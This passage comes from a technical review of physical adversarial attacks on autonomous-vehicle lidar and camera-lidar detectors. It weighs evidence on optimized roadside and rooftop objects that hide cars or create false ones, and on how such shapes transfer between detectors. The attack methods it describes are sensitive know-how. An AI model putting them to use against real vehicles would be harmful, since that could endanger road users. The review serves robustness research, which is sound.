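The plain cone serves as a control, but the lidar part of the test is doubtful. Guesmi and Shafique list the VLP-16's minimum range as 1 m, more than twice the distance to the cone. Enlarging the points also enlarges any error in them, so a 1 cm error in the laboratory becomes 6.7 cm at full size. If the 2 cm limit on vertex movement applied here too, the printed cone differed from the plain one by at most 3 mm along each axis. The printer, with a precision of 0.38 mm, could reproduce that difference, but the lidar may not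 have been accurate enough to measure it.

Measurement error affects both cones, so it can't alone explain why the system found one and missed the other. But the published counts are for the two sensors together. If the lidar network often missed the plain cone as well, the camera may account for most of the difference. Separate counts for each network would show whether it does.

The test also favours the attack. Cao, Wang and colleagues optimized the cone using a picture and a scan of the same model road on which they tested it. They also tested it only in one small area, which they chose because the system detected the plain cone most often there. This allows a clean comparison with the plain cone, but it doesn't show whether the optimized cone would stay hidden as a car approached. For lidar alone, the 75 cm cube is better evidence.

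### Changing the label

A detector can also find an object and give it the wrong class. Cao and colleagues used LiDAR-Adv to try to cause this error in Apollo 2.0. They started from a cube, a sphere, a tetrahedron and a cylinder, and for each shape they targeted the four labels that Apollo had not originally given it. The attack succeeded for 75% of the target labels with the cube and the tetrahedron, 100% with the sphere, 50% with the cylinder, and 75% overall.

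These percentages are consistent with four attempts per shape, one for each target label. If so, the overall figure is 12 successes in 16 attempts, and the sphere and the cylinder differ by only two successes, which is too few to conclude that round objects are easier to mislabel. In one example, Apollo labelled an optimized mesh as a pedestrian.

The label experiments have no baseline of plain, unoptimized shapes. None of the four starting shapes resembles a car or a person, so Apollo may classify them with low confidence, and a small turn or a different distance might be enough to change the label. It would be useful to test the plain shapes at many poses to see how often this happens. Cao and colleagues printed only an object meant to go undetected, which doesn't show whether a wrong label would survive a real scan.

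Semantic segmentation networks assign a class to every point in the scan instead of drawing boxes around objects. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) attacked these networks in a separate paper from their drone study. They argue that placing a few objects by the roadside could be enough to change the labels, because the network's output depends on the surrounding scene. An attack on such a network could change the class of points on the road or on other objects.

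### Small objects reported as vehicles

A roadside object can also make a detector report a car that isn't there. Guesmi and Shafique describe a 2021 attack of this kind by Yang and others (not the PIXOR group). With full access to PointRCNN, Yang's group optimized the vertices of a mesh until the network reported a vehicle at the mesh's position. For PointPillars and PV-RCNN, they used a genetic algorithm that needed no access to the networks' internals. They printed the objects and tested them on a real road. They also ran Apollo in a driving simulator, where it stopped suddenly or changed lanes. Guesmi and Shafique report high success rates but give no figures.

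Their printer could make objects no larger than 45 cm by 45 cm by 41 cm. Seen from behind, an object of that size covers about 8% of the area of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high. Detectors may classify such small objects as cars because they are trained on many cars that return few points. In KITTI, about one in ten of the cars that Cheng and colleagues counted (2,898 of 28,742) had ten points or fewer.

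Cars that return few lidar points are mostly far away or hidden behind something. A network that mainly learns what patterns of points look like may also report a car when a similar pattern appears close to the sensor, where a real car would return hundreds of points. Guesmi and Shafique describe a laser-spoofing attack by Sun and others (2020) that used this weakness. The attack copied the points of distant and partly hidden cars into the space just in front of the sensor, and detectors reported cars there.

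When a detector mistakes a small object for a car, the scan itself contains evidence of the error. A real car would block most of the beams aimed at it, but most of them pass around the small object, through the rest of the space a car would fill, and hit the road or a wall behind it. PointPillars doesn't receive this information directly, because its input contains only the pillars with points in them. It therefore can't distinguish a space that beams passed through from one that no beam reached.

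According to Guesmi and Shafique, the objects still worked when Yang's group applied two existing defences, removing outlying points and adding random noise. This is plausible because the points come from a real, compact surface, so a filter for isolated points has little to remove and small random shifts leave the general arrangement intact. Yang's group also proposed a defence that uses the physical characteristics of lidar sensors to identify adversarial objects.

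The right baseline for false vehicle detections is the rate for an ordinary object of the same size in the same place, such as a box or a bin. Detectors sometimes report cars where there are only bushes or walls, so counting every false car near the optimized object would overstate the effect of the optimization.

Laser spoofing and physical objects are harder to separate in attacks that create false obstacles than in attacks that hide objects. Cheng and colleagues classify a 2023 method by Wang and others, which creates false obstacles from only a few points, as an adversarial-object attack, while Guesmi and Shafique classify it as spoofing. The difference matters when weighing the evidence, because a spoofing device can place points that no small solid object could produce.

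### Newer versions of Apollo

The hiding results come from Apollo 2.0, 2.5 and 5.5. Guesmi and Shafique report that version 6.0 bases its lidar module on PointPillars. An object optimized to disturb the fixed quantities that the earlier networks receive for each cell may not disturb the features that PointPillars learns, so these results may not hold for later versions. The change doesn't make the newer module safe, though, since PointPillars was among the networks that Yang's group attacked with roadside objects.

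Camera-lidar fusion has also changed. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested only systems that combine two separate networks with hand-written rules, though they explain how to adapt their loss to a single network that merges camera and lidar data. The traffic cone that Cui and colleagues built in 2026 targets detectors that use a single network of this kind.

Cheng and colleagues write that few studies of physical attacks share their code or set-up, and that differences in hardware make fair comparison difficult. Cao, Wang and colleagues did release their code and data, so other groups can repeat the simulated part of MSF-ADV. Repeating the trial with the 75 cm cube would require a car with a similar lidar. Several drives past each object would give better evidence than more frames from a single drive.

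## Rooftop objects that hide the vehicle under them

An object on a car's roof leaves the car's own lidar points in place. Tu and colleagues simulated such objects by only adding points to recorded scans, and in many of these tests the detectors missed cars they had detected without the object.

The size limits allow a mesh 1.4 m wide, which is larger than the word "cargo" suggests. At 20 m from the sensor, a rounded object of that width rising 50 cm to 1 m above the roof would return roughly 60 to 120 points, compared with about 270 from the back of a car. Seen from above, it would cover about a quarter of the car's footprint.

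### Shared columns or unfamiliar cargo

One explanation is that the object's points corrupt the features of the columns they share with the car. In PIXOR, a car's roof and an object above it occupy different height layers of the same overhead pixel, and the network's first layer computes weighted sums across all heights. Suppose an occupied roof voxel adds 1 to a feature that counts as evidence for a car, and an occupied voxel 30 cm higher subtracts 1. The two cancel out, even though the roof's points haven't changed. An optimizer can search for the arrangement of voxels that cancels the most evidence. PointPillars takes the maximum of each of 64 features over the points in a pillar, so a point on the object can replace the roof's value for any of them. Later layers combine information from a wide area, so the disturbance spreads to proposals over the rest of the car.

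The other explanation is that unfamiliar rooftop cargo is enough to confuse the network. Tu and colleagues note that such objects are rare in the training data and that their optimized shapes lie far outside it. The network has therefore had little training in detecting cars with something on the roof.

If detectors miss the car mainly because the cargo is unfamiliar, a plain sphere should hide nearly as many cars as an optimized shape of similar size, and the form of the detector's input should matter little. If they miss it mainly because the object's points fall in the same vertical columns as the car's, the exact arrangement of the points should matter, and detectors that process 3D structure before flattening the scene should miss fewer cars. Both explanations could be partly true, since the network's response to unfamiliar input also depends on how it represents that input.

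### Results on four detectors

Tu and colleagues optimized a universal shape for each of four detectors on KITTI. They used their genetic search for all four because gradients cannot pass through some of the detectors. The success rate in the table is the share of detections lost.

| Detector | What the main network receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR (density version) | soft point counts in voxels | 80.9% |
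| PIXOR | occupied and empty voxels | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | learned pillar features | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | raw points | 32.3% |

A shape optimized for a second copy of PIXOR, trained from a different random starting point, hid 72.1% of the cars, about 5 percentage points less than for the first copy. The gap between the two versions of PIXOR in the table could therefore come from chance in training. The gaps of 20 points to PointPillars and 45 to PointRCNN are much larger.

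Tu and colleagues write that an attacker could 3D-print the mesh and put it on any vehicle, but they tested no printed object.

"Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection" also tested a plain sphere, the shape from which the optimization started. On the density version of PIXOR, the sphere had little effect on recall at any IoU threshold, while the optimized shapes lowered recall sharply. This is evidence against unfamiliar cargo as the main cause, at least for that detector. The paper gives the comparison only as a graph and does not repeat it for the other three detectors, so it is unknown how much of PointPillars' 57.5% attack success rate a plain sphere would have produced. Ordinary objects such as the canoe did hide some cars from the standard PIXOR, so a weak result for one sphere does not show that unoptimized cargo is harmless.

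### Changing only the input

PIXOR and PointRCNN differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Tu and colleagues therefore built PIXOR\*, a variant that has the same main network and training routine as PIXOR but receives the learned pillar features of PointPillars instead of occupancy voxels. The attack did much less damage to PIXOR\* than to PIXOR.

A difference in the input can explain why one network was more robust. A lack of rooftop cargo in the training data can't by itself, because both networks learned from the same KITTI scans. The small network that produces the pillar features processes each point's height before the maximum combines the points, so it could learn to treat a point far above the others differently. Tu and colleagues similarly suggest that processing individual points before combining different heights makes a detector more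 robust to rooftop objects.

The test leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The result is again a graph of recall against IoU threshold, with no success rate to compare with the 77.3%. Without a test of a plain sphere on PIXOR\*, it is also unclear whether the learned input makes the network less sensitive to any rooftop object or makes a good shape harder for the search to find. PointPillars, which uses the same kind of input, still stopped detecting more than half of the cars.

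Later evidence also suggests that the input is only part of the explanation. Chandorkar et al. found that a pillar-based detector with a pre-trained main network was highly robust to one attack that changes a scan's points directly, even though detectors with the same type of output layers did badly against that attack in their other tests. They credit the combination of pillar input and pre-trained network. The attack involves no rooftop object, so the result carries over only loosely, but it suggests that two pillar-based detectors may differ greatly in robustness.

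Tu and colleagues also retrained PIXOR with random meshes on car roofs, keeping the input format the same. A new shape optimized against the retrained network hid far fewer cars. Unfamiliarity with rooftop objects therefore contributes to PIXOR's weakness, even though a plain sphere alone did little to the density version.

### Near and distant cars

The success rate also depends on where the car is. Tu and colleagues measured it across the scene and found that the attack on PointRCNN almost never worked close to the sensor but worked much more often farther away.

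They think PointRCNN is harder to fool at close range because it can propose a box from every point on a car. Based on the beam spacing of the HDL-64E lidar, the back of a car would return around 1,000 points at 10 m and about 40 at 50 m. The attack has to suppress all of the good proposals, and there may be 25 times as many at 10 m as at 50 m. The overhead-grid detectors don't have this protection, because a car covers the same number of grid positions at any distance.

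A distant car is also easier to miss because it has fewer lidar points. With only 40 points, its detection score may already be close to the threshold, and any disturbance might push it under. Testing a plain sphere at the same distances would show how much of the increase in success rate comes from the optimized shape, but the published maps cover only optimized shapes.

The two versions of PIXOR give clearer evidence that the input matters, because they show opposite patterns. Nearby cars were the easiest to hide from the density version and the hardest to hide from the occupancy version. Tu and colleagues suspect that the precision of the input explains the difference. At 10 m, about four or five beams hit each 10 cm square of a surface facing the sensor. Each point changes the density version's input, so the attacker can control it finely, while the occupancy version's input is the same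 whether a square gets one point or five. At 50 m, fewer than one in five squares gets any points, and the two inputs carry much more similar information.

Unfamiliar cargo alone can't explain this reversal, because the same rooftop position is equally unusual for both versions. Because success varies with distance, the average success rate also depends on the mix of near and far cars in the test set.

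### A second test by the same group

The 77% for PIXOR doesn't seem typical of lidar detectors. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a different lidar-only detector with a rooftop mesh and hid 31.9% of the cars on KITTI. On XENITH, a dataset of 77,818 vehicles that self-driving cars recorded in North American cities, they hid 23.8%. They used the same rule for counting a lost car as in 2020 and a slightly larger size limit. They also improved the simulation by comparing the depths of the object's points and the recorded points and discarding the hidden ones. This may explain part of the drop from 77%, but most of it probably comes from the detector.

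That study mainly targeted MMF, a detector that merges lidar and camera features. Meshes with a random shape and surface colour hid 5.7% of cars on KITTI and 5.1% on XENITH. Meshes optimized only through the lidar part of the network hid 8.0% and 9.5%, just 2 to 4 percentage points more than the random meshes. Optimizing through the camera part instead, where surface colour matters as well as shape, raised the rates to 26.1% and 42.8%.

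The camera therefore made the detector less sensitive to lidar points from the roof and opened another way to attack it. In 2021, Tu and colleagues did not report results for random meshes against the lidar-only detector, so it isn't clear how much of the 31.9% against it depends on the optimization. Their attack on MMF grew stronger as they relaxed the size limit. This fits either explanation, since a larger object both adds more points to the car's columns and looks less like anything in the training data.

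### Five detectors with a plain sphere

Cheng and colleagues put the starting sphere on cars for all five of their detectors and compared it with shapes made by their own method and by that of Tu and colleagues. The table shows the relative drop in mAP on KITTI, in percent, first in BEV and then for 3D boxes. The last column shows the higher figure from two versions of Cheng and colleagues' loss.

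| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | Method of Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1 / 26.3 | 12.2 / 36.3 | 23.6 / 44.3 |
| PointRCNN | 10.2 / 15.3 | 15.5 / 22.4 | 26.7 / 37.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5 / 21.5 | 2.3 / 7.0 | 14.0 / 32.0 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2 / 11.2 | 13.1 / 21.5 | 15.0 / 29.8 |
| SECOND | 1.3 / 9.6 | 3.3 / 12.7 | 7.8 / 17.5 |

For PointPillars, the sphere accounts for about 30% of the best result in BEV and 59% in 3D. The BEV share is the better measure of hiding, because a box whose only error is being too tall fails the 3D test but not the BEV test.

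Cheng and colleagues measured a drop of 12.2% for PointPillars with the method of Tu and colleagues, who had reported 57.5%. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since average precision can still count a car whose score has fallen below the detector's threshold. Cheng and colleagues also followed the gradient instead of using the genetic search. They took the network's weights from a public code library and set the reflectance of every point to zero. If that network had learned to use reflectance, as the published PointPillars does, its input was unusual even before they added an object. Given these differences, the 12.2% neither refutes nor replicates the 57.5%.

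In the KITTI comparison, the new method's BEV drop was at least twice the sphere's on every detector, so the cargo's shape clearly mattered, not just its presence.

The evidence for the shared-column account is mixed. SECOND processes its voxels in 3D before flattening them, and its BEV drop was only a third of PointPillars' drop, which fits the account. But Cheng and colleagues found the reverse of the original study's order for PointPillars and PointRCNN, even when they used the original method. Shared columns also can't explain why an optimized shape works on PointRCNN, which has no columns and had the largest BEV drop of the five. PointRCNN's network learns from each point's neighbourhood, so rooftop points probably affect how it classifies and boxes the car's points, though neither study tested this directly.

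### The sphere in simulated scenes

Cheng and colleagues then tested their KITTI-optimized shapes on a dataset that imitates KITTI, with scans from the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The table has the same layout as the last one, with drops in BEV and 3D mAP in percent.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | Method of Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 33.5 / 48.3 | 35.8 / 50.8 | 46.0 / 61.9 |
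| PV-RCNN | 37.9 / 41.2 | 25.4 / 27.9 | 37.6 / 40.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 29.1 / 32.0 | 27.3 / 29.6 | 29.0 / 32.0 |
| SECOND | 43.9 / 47.0 | 38.8 / 41.3 | 43.0 / 46.1 |

On PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND, the sphere did at least as well as the optimized shapes. Its effect was 33 times as large here as on KITTI for SECOND, and 25 times as large for Voxel R-CNN. SECOND had been the most robust detector on KITTI in BEV, but here it was the most sensitive of the four to the sphere.

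The unfamiliar-cargo account fits these results better. The detectors were trained on real KITTI scans, so the whole simulated scene differed somewhat from their training data, and many cars may have been only just detectable before anything was put on their roofs. Almost any object could then make the detectors miss them. Voxel R-CNN's BEV drop was 29.1% with a sphere and 29.0% with an optimized shape, so it may well have missed mostly the same cars with both.

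However, the way Cheng and colleagues labelled the CARLA scans probably inflates the drops. The dataset labels points but has no boxes, so they ran the attacked detector on the unaltered scans and used its boxes as the ground truth, keeping those that overlapped a car's points by more than 70%. A new box then counts as wrong if it moves too far from the detector's earlier box, even if it moves closer to the car. Suppose the original box for a 4 m car is 50 cm too far forward, and the sphere shifts it to 30 cm too far back. The two boxes are 80 cm apart and have an IoU of 0.67, so the car counts as missed. Measured against the real car, the new box has an IoU of 0.86, which is better than the original box. This labelling method adds losses for any object that disturbs the boxes, including the sphere, which would make the difference between shapes harder to see.

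The test also uses shapes optimized for KITTI, and optimizing on the simulated scans might produce shapes that beat the sphere on all of these detectors. The CARLA results therefore show that a particular optimized shape can lose its advantage when the scenes change. They do not show that a plain sphere works as well as any shape could.

On PointRCNN, the optimized shapes kept a 12.5-point advantage over the sphere in BEV. On PointPillars, the BEV drop was 60.2% with Tu and colleagues' method and 67.9% with the new score-based loss. Cheng and colleagues compared the sphere and the optimized shapes on PointPillars more fully in simulated drives.

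### Simulated drives with and without noise

The four drives, also in CARLA, put a car with an object on its roof in situations where another car has to detect it. In the first, the target car suddenly merges into the other car's lane. In the other three, the car with the detector follows a leading vehicle, avoids an unexpected obstacle while following one, or overtakes a car that blocks its view of the vehicle it is following. Cheng and colleagues ran PointPillars on each drive with clean scans and again with random noise added. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.7, first for clean scans and then for noisy ones. Lower numbers mean that the object reduced detection accuracy more.

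| Drive | No object | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | Method of Cheng and colleagues (logit loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Following | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Following, with an obstacle | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.26 |
| Overtaking | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.21 |

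With clean scans, the average mAP over the four drives falls from 0.59 with no object to 0.51 with the sphere and 0.34 with the optimized shape. The drop with the sphere is about a third of the drop with the optimized shape. With noisy scans, the averages are 0.66, 0.36 and 0.21, and the drop with the sphere is two-thirds of the drop with the optimized shape.

The gap between the sphere and the optimized shape is almost the same in both conditions, at 0.16 without noise and 0.15 with it. Noise does increase the effect of having any object on the roof, from 0.08 to 0.30. For PointPillars, then, the shape and the presence of cargo both help hide the vehicle, and their relative importance depends on how noisy the scan is. The method of Tu and colleagues gained little over the sphere in either condition, and nothing on the drive with an obstacle.

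The noisy results are harder to trust because, without an object, noise improved detection on three of the four drives, raising mAP from 0.35 to 0.51 on the overtaking drive. A little noise may make simulated scans more like the real ones the network was trained on. But Cheng and colleagues give the noise a standard deviation of 0.2 without a unit. If they mean 0.2 m, the noise would often move a point out of its 16 cm pillar, and it's hard to see why that would help a detector. They also report a single figure for each drive and condition, with no spread over repeated runs.

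If the noise is that large, it would blur most of the fine detail on the object's surface, so the optimized shape's advantage would have to come from coarser features, such as its height or footprint. A plain box with the same overall dimensions would test this.

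## Whether a shape made for one detector fools another

Researchers usually test an adversarial shape on the detector they optimized it against. An attacker on a public road would rarely know which detector an approaching car runs, let alone have a copy of it, so the attack would depend on transfer, which is a shape's ability to fool a detector it wasn't optimized against.

The unknown detector could be the same design retrained from a different random start, or a different design. It could also have been trained on other data, or receive its scans from another model of lidar, which changes where the points land. A detector in a commercial car would probably differ from the attacker's in most of these ways at once. Tu et al. and Cheng et al. mostly changed only the design, and tested detectors that had all been trained on KITTI. Two networks trained on the same few thousand scans are likely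 to share more weaknesses than two trained on different roads with different sensors, so fooling a second detector was probably easier in these tests than it would be with a commercial car.

### Two copies of one detector

Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR twice with different random seeds and optimized a rooftop shape for each copy. The shape made for the first copy hid 77.3% of the cars from that copy but only 53.9% from the second. The shape made for the second copy hid 72.1% from that copy and 73.5% from the first.

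They conclude that knowing a detector's architecture is enough for a strong transfer attack. That seems fair for PIXOR, since even the weaker result is over half. But the results in the two directions differ by 20 points, although the networks differ only in their random start. The test covered thousands of cars, so sampling error is well under one point, and the gap must come from the training or from the random search for the shape. Results for different designs also come from a single shape and a single trained network each, so gaps of 10 or 15 points between designs could easily be chance.

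### Four detectors

The same study tested each of four shapes on each of four detectors. The columns show the detector a shape was made on, and the rows show the detector it was tested on. The numbers are the share of detections lost at an IoU threshold of 0.7 in bird's-eye view (BEV).

| Tested on | Shape made on PIXOR | Shape made on PIXOR (density) | Shape made on PointRCNN | Shape made on PointPillars |
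|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR (density) | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillars | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

The two versions of PIXOR share most of their weaknesses. The shape optimized for PointPillars hid 54.9% of the cars from PIXOR, but the shape optimized for PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillars. That 47-point gap is more than twice the gap between the two versions of PIXOR, so it is probably real. The PointRCNN shape likewise hid more cars from PIXOR (33.3%) than the PIXOR shape hid from PointRCNN (20.1%), but a 13-point gap is too small to support a conclusion.

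Optimization may contribute little to some of these results. Unaltered everyday objects hid up to 27% of the cars from PIXOR, so the 33.3% hidden by the shape made for PointRCNN is only a modest gain. There is no plain-shape baseline for PointPillars, so the 8.2% there may be no more than any object of that size would cause.

### Point-level reasoning as an explanation

Tu and colleagues suggest that processing individual points before a detector merges different heights explains both the asymmetry and the resistance to direct attack. A shape can fool PIXOR by filling the right voxels above the roof, but PointPillars may barely react to that pattern. A shape that disturbs PointPillars still fills voxels above the roof in PIXOR's input, and PIXOR is easy to disturb.

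This explains why the PIXOR shapes do badly on PointPillars and PointRCNN, but not why PointPillars lost 57.5% of its detections to the shape made for it. Processing points individually seems to change which shape an attacker needs, but not to rule out an effective one. PointRCNN did resist the shape made for it, although that could be because it proposes many boxes for nearby cars.

PIXOR\* differs from PIXOR only in taking pillar features as input, so testing each network's shape on the other would isolate the effect of the input on transfer. The published comparison shows only that PIXOR\* resists direct attack better than PIXOR.

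Cheng and colleagues' results on five detectors provide another check on this idea. They found PointPillars the most vulnerable to shapes made on other detectors and Voxel R-CNN the most robust. PointPillars merges heights earliest of the five, and Voxel R-CNN processes its voxels in 3D first, so these results fit the idea if it extends from points to voxels. PointRCNN is the exception. It never merges heights, yet a shape made on PointPillars cut its accuracy by 21.2%, more than a plain sphere did in either BEV (10.2%) or 3D (15.3%).

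The explanation also leaves out which detector the shape was optimized against. Cheng and colleagues propose that detectors that are easier to attack produce shapes that transfer better, because PointPillars gave the most transferable shapes in their tests and Voxel R-CNN the least. The older results contradict this as a general rule, since the two versions of PIXOR were the easiest to attack but their shapes did the least damage to PointPillars. In both studies, shapes transferred better from PointPillars and PointRCNN, which learn from the coordinates of individual points, than from the voxel detectors PIXOR and Voxel R-CNN. A shape optimized against a detector that uses precise coordinates may have to disrupt detection in a way that doesn't depend on where voxel boundaries fall. This is a guess from four source detectors, and nobody has tested it directly.

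### Shapes that transfer no better than a sphere

In Cheng and colleagues' transfer table, the rows are the detectors the shapes were made for, as the layout labels them, although the caption puts those detectors in the columns. The Voxel R-CNN row shows that the layout is right. Its largest drops in BEV mAP are 7.1% for PointPillars, 10.0% for PointRCNN, 5.3% for PV-RCNN and 1.8% for SECOND. A plain sphere cut the same four detectors' BEV mAP by 7.1%, 10.2%, 6.5% and 1.3%. This similarity makes sense if shapes made for Voxel R-CNN were about as harmful to the other detectors as a sphere. If the row instead listed results on Voxel R-CNN, the similarity would be a strange coincidence, because a sphere cut that detector's mAP by only 1.2%.

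Shapes made on Voxel R-CNN therefore had almost no effect on other detectors beyond that of having an object on the roof. Part of the reason may be that the optimizer took steps 100 times smaller for Voxel R-CNN than for PointRCNN, so the mesh may have stayed close to the sphere it started from. Voxel R-CNN was sensitive to these small changes, since the shapes cut its BEV mAP by about 15%, but the other detectors were not.

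Shapes optimized on PointRCNN did far better on some targets. The best of them cut the BEV mAP of PointPillars by 24.4%, about as much as shapes optimized on PointPillars (23.3% to 25.5% with score-based losses). It cut 3D mAP by 57.3%, compared with 46.5% for the best shape optimized on PointPillars. A PointRCNN shape cut the 3D mAP of SECOND by 26.7%, compared with 17.5% for a shape optimized on SECOND. An attack with full access to a detector should do at least as well as a shape transferred from another, so the optimizations on PointPillars and SECOND must have stopped well short of the strongest shape available.

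On PV-RCNN, three of the four shapes made for PointRCNN were less effective in BEV than a plain sphere, and the fourth exceeded the sphere by only 2.5 points. A shape can be very effective against one detector it was not made for and still be less effective than a sphere against another.

Size may explain part of the good results, since a larger footprint was the only mesh property that consistently improved transfer in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The larger steps used for PointRCNN would let its mesh spread further towards the edges of the permitted box. If so, some of the apparent shared weakness comes from a bigger object covering more of the car's columns. Separating the two effects would require a plain box with the same footprint as the mesh, rather than a sphere of the original size.

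Cheng and colleagues found that the logit loss did not improve transfer the way it does in attacks on image classifiers. With PointRCNN's second stage as the source, the score loss cut the BEV mAP of PointPillars by 24.4% and the logit loss by 10.4%. With the first stage as the source, the logit loss was slightly worse on PointPillars (16.2% against 17.4%) but better on the other three targets. On SECOND, it raised the drop in 3D mAP from 9.7% to 24.9%. The logit loss therefore doesn't help reliably, and one run per combination is too few to tell when it does.

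### Steering by a surrogate

The black-box search of Cheng and colleagues follows a surrogate detector's gradient but keeps a step only if it also lowers the target detector's loss. The table compares the resulting drop in BEV mAP with the drops caused by a plain sphere and by a shape optimized with full access to the target. The surrogate was PointRCNN for every target except PointRCNN itself, for which it was PointPillars. The PointRCNN row gives the better of the results for that detector's two stages.

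| Target | Plain sphere | Surrogate-guided shape | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% | 17.5% | 23.6% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 7.8% | 14.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 5.5% | 7.8% |

On PointRCNN, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN, the optimized shape beat a plain sphere on the roof by only about one point or less. The gain was substantial only on PointPillars and, from a low base, on SECOND. PV-RCNN did worse as the surrogate, with results on PointPillars, PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND all within 0.3 points of the sphere's. Cheng and colleagues call PointPillars the most effective surrogate, but shapes optimized against PointRCNN did as well or better on all three detectors that both surrogates were used to attack.

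Using the target detector to guide the search didn't clearly improve transfer. The best shape made for PointRCNN, without using PointPillars, cut the BEV mAP of PointPillars by 24.4%, compared with 17.5% for the guided search. But the two results may come from different loss functions. If the guided search used the default logit loss, the comparable unguided result is 10.4%, so guidance did help. A likely weakness of the guided search is that it accepts or rejects each step based on one scan, so it can discard a change that would help on most cars.

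The attack also assumes considerable access to the target. Its loss depends on the scores and positions of the target's proposals before the final selection, which aren't available from a car on the road. An attacker would need the software on a bench, and could then often extract the network and attack it directly.

Searches that use only a detector's outputs have done poorly on newer benchmarks too. On nuScenes and Waymo data, Chandorkar et al. tested a black-box attack that moves the points of a scan. It was the least effective of their attacks on every model, typically lowering performance by less than 2.6%. The attack adds no physical object, so the result is only indirect evidence about shapes.

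### Transfer between Apollo's fusion systems

Cao, Wang and colleagues report that shapes from MSF-ADV, the camera-and-lidar attack on road objects, transferred among four fusion systems with an average success rate of around 75%. This is much higher than the 8% between PIXOR and PointPillars, but the two numbers measure different things.

The four systems combine each of two lidar networks with each of two camera networks, so every system shares one network with two of the other three. If the average covers every ordered pair of different systems, then in eight of the twelve pairs the shape had already been optimized against one of the target's two networks. The two lidar networks also come from the same company and take the same kind of input.

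The test used only the toy car. Each shape was fitted to a single road scene, and an attack succeeded only if both networks missed the shape. A universal rooftop shape has to hide the car below it, rather than itself, in thousands of scenes. Requiring both networks to miss the shape lowers the MSF-ADV figure, while the shared networks and the fitting to single scenes raise it, so no simple correction would make it comparable to the figures for rooftop shapes.

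In their miniature road test, Cao, Wang and colleagues ran one transfer trial, using Apollo's older lidar network. The system missed the optimized cone at 17 of 20 positions and the plain cone at four. Of the 16 positions where it detected the plain cone, it missed the optimized one at 14, or 87.5%. The camera network stayed the same, so the trial tested transfer only between lidar networks.

### Sparse and transformer detectors

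Few of these results involve the kind of detector that leads current benchmarks. The broadest recent test of physical objects is *OBJVanish*, which optimizes objects that a pedestrian carries. It optimized them against PointRCNN and measured the average attack success over six detectors, including SAFDNet and VoxelNeXt, which compute features only where the scan has points. An attack succeeded if the detector reported no box or only a box with an IoU below 0.1.

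The optimized combinations succeeded 87.7% of the time on average across six detectors, including PointRCNN, the detector used for the optimization. Random combinations from the same lists of verbs, objects and poses succeeded 71.0% of the time, so most of the effect needed no optimization. Optimizing only the verb did worse than random, at 62.8%. In the main simulated test, the method reached 94.6% on PointRCNN. If that figure applies here, the other five detectors averaged about 86%.

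This is good transfer, but carried objects have an advantage that rooftop shapes lack. A box or an open umbrella in front of a person blocks beams that would have hit the body, so every detector loses those points, however it processes the rest. In the same study, changing only the structure of the pedestrian model worked mainly on detectors that read raw points. In the first of three simulated scenes, it cut the detection rates of two such detectors, PointRCNN from 89.6% to 52.1% and IA-SSD from 83.6% to 23.4%, while VoxelNeXt's rate fell only from 83.1% to 82.9%. Adding objects in that scene brought the rates of all six detectors down to between 21% and 38%.

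Work on other attacks covers more architectures. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) maps which narrow wedges of a scan matter most to a detector, then removes the points in them. With 30 wedges removed, a map made on PointPillars again worked better against SECOND than SECOND's own map, succeeding 94.8% of the time versus 88.1%. A map combining both detectors reached 99.4% on PointPillars. This suggests that detectors rely on much the same parts of a car, but it is weaker evidence on whether the same extra points confuse them.

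*Transferable universal adversarial attack against 3D object detection with latent feature disruption* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing attacks on lidar scenes as typically fitted to a single sample and poor at transferring. *Mirage* (2026) plants a hidden trigger in a detector's training data, and reports that a trigger designed on the detector 3DSSD also works on PointPillars and SECOND. It makes no claim for transformers or for networks that take the scan as a range image, because they represent the data so differently. *ATLAS* (2026) does test transformers, along with detectors that combine several scans or add cameras, but it simulates laser spoofing, which can place or remove points in ways that a solid object can't. None of the three papers settles whether a rooftop mesh would fool a transformer trained on millions of scans.

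### What an attacker without the detector would need

For an attacker who faces one unknown detector, a shape's worst result matters as much as its average. In the four-detector test by Tu and colleagues, the shape made for PIXOR had an average success rate of 31% on the other three detectors, with a range of 8% to 66%. The shape made for PointPillars averaged 41% and never fell below 28%, so it is the best of the four for an attacker who has to guess, though it would still leave most cars visible to PointRCNN and the density version of PIXOR.

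To show that an attacker doesn't need to know the detector, a study would have to fix the shape first, then test it on detectors from families not used in the optimization, trained on other data and reading a different sensor. In Cheng and colleagues' CARLA test, changing only the scans erased the optimized shapes' advantage over a sphere on three detectors. Each detector tested would need its own baseline, a plain shape with the same footprint, because a sphere's effect on BEV mAP varied from 1% to 10% between detectors trained on the same scans. The study would also need several trained copies of each detector, because two copies of PIXOR differed by 20 points. Finally, the shape would have to keep working over a whole approach, because a car that is missed in some scans and detected in the rest can still be tracked.

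## Why built objects scan differently from simulated ones

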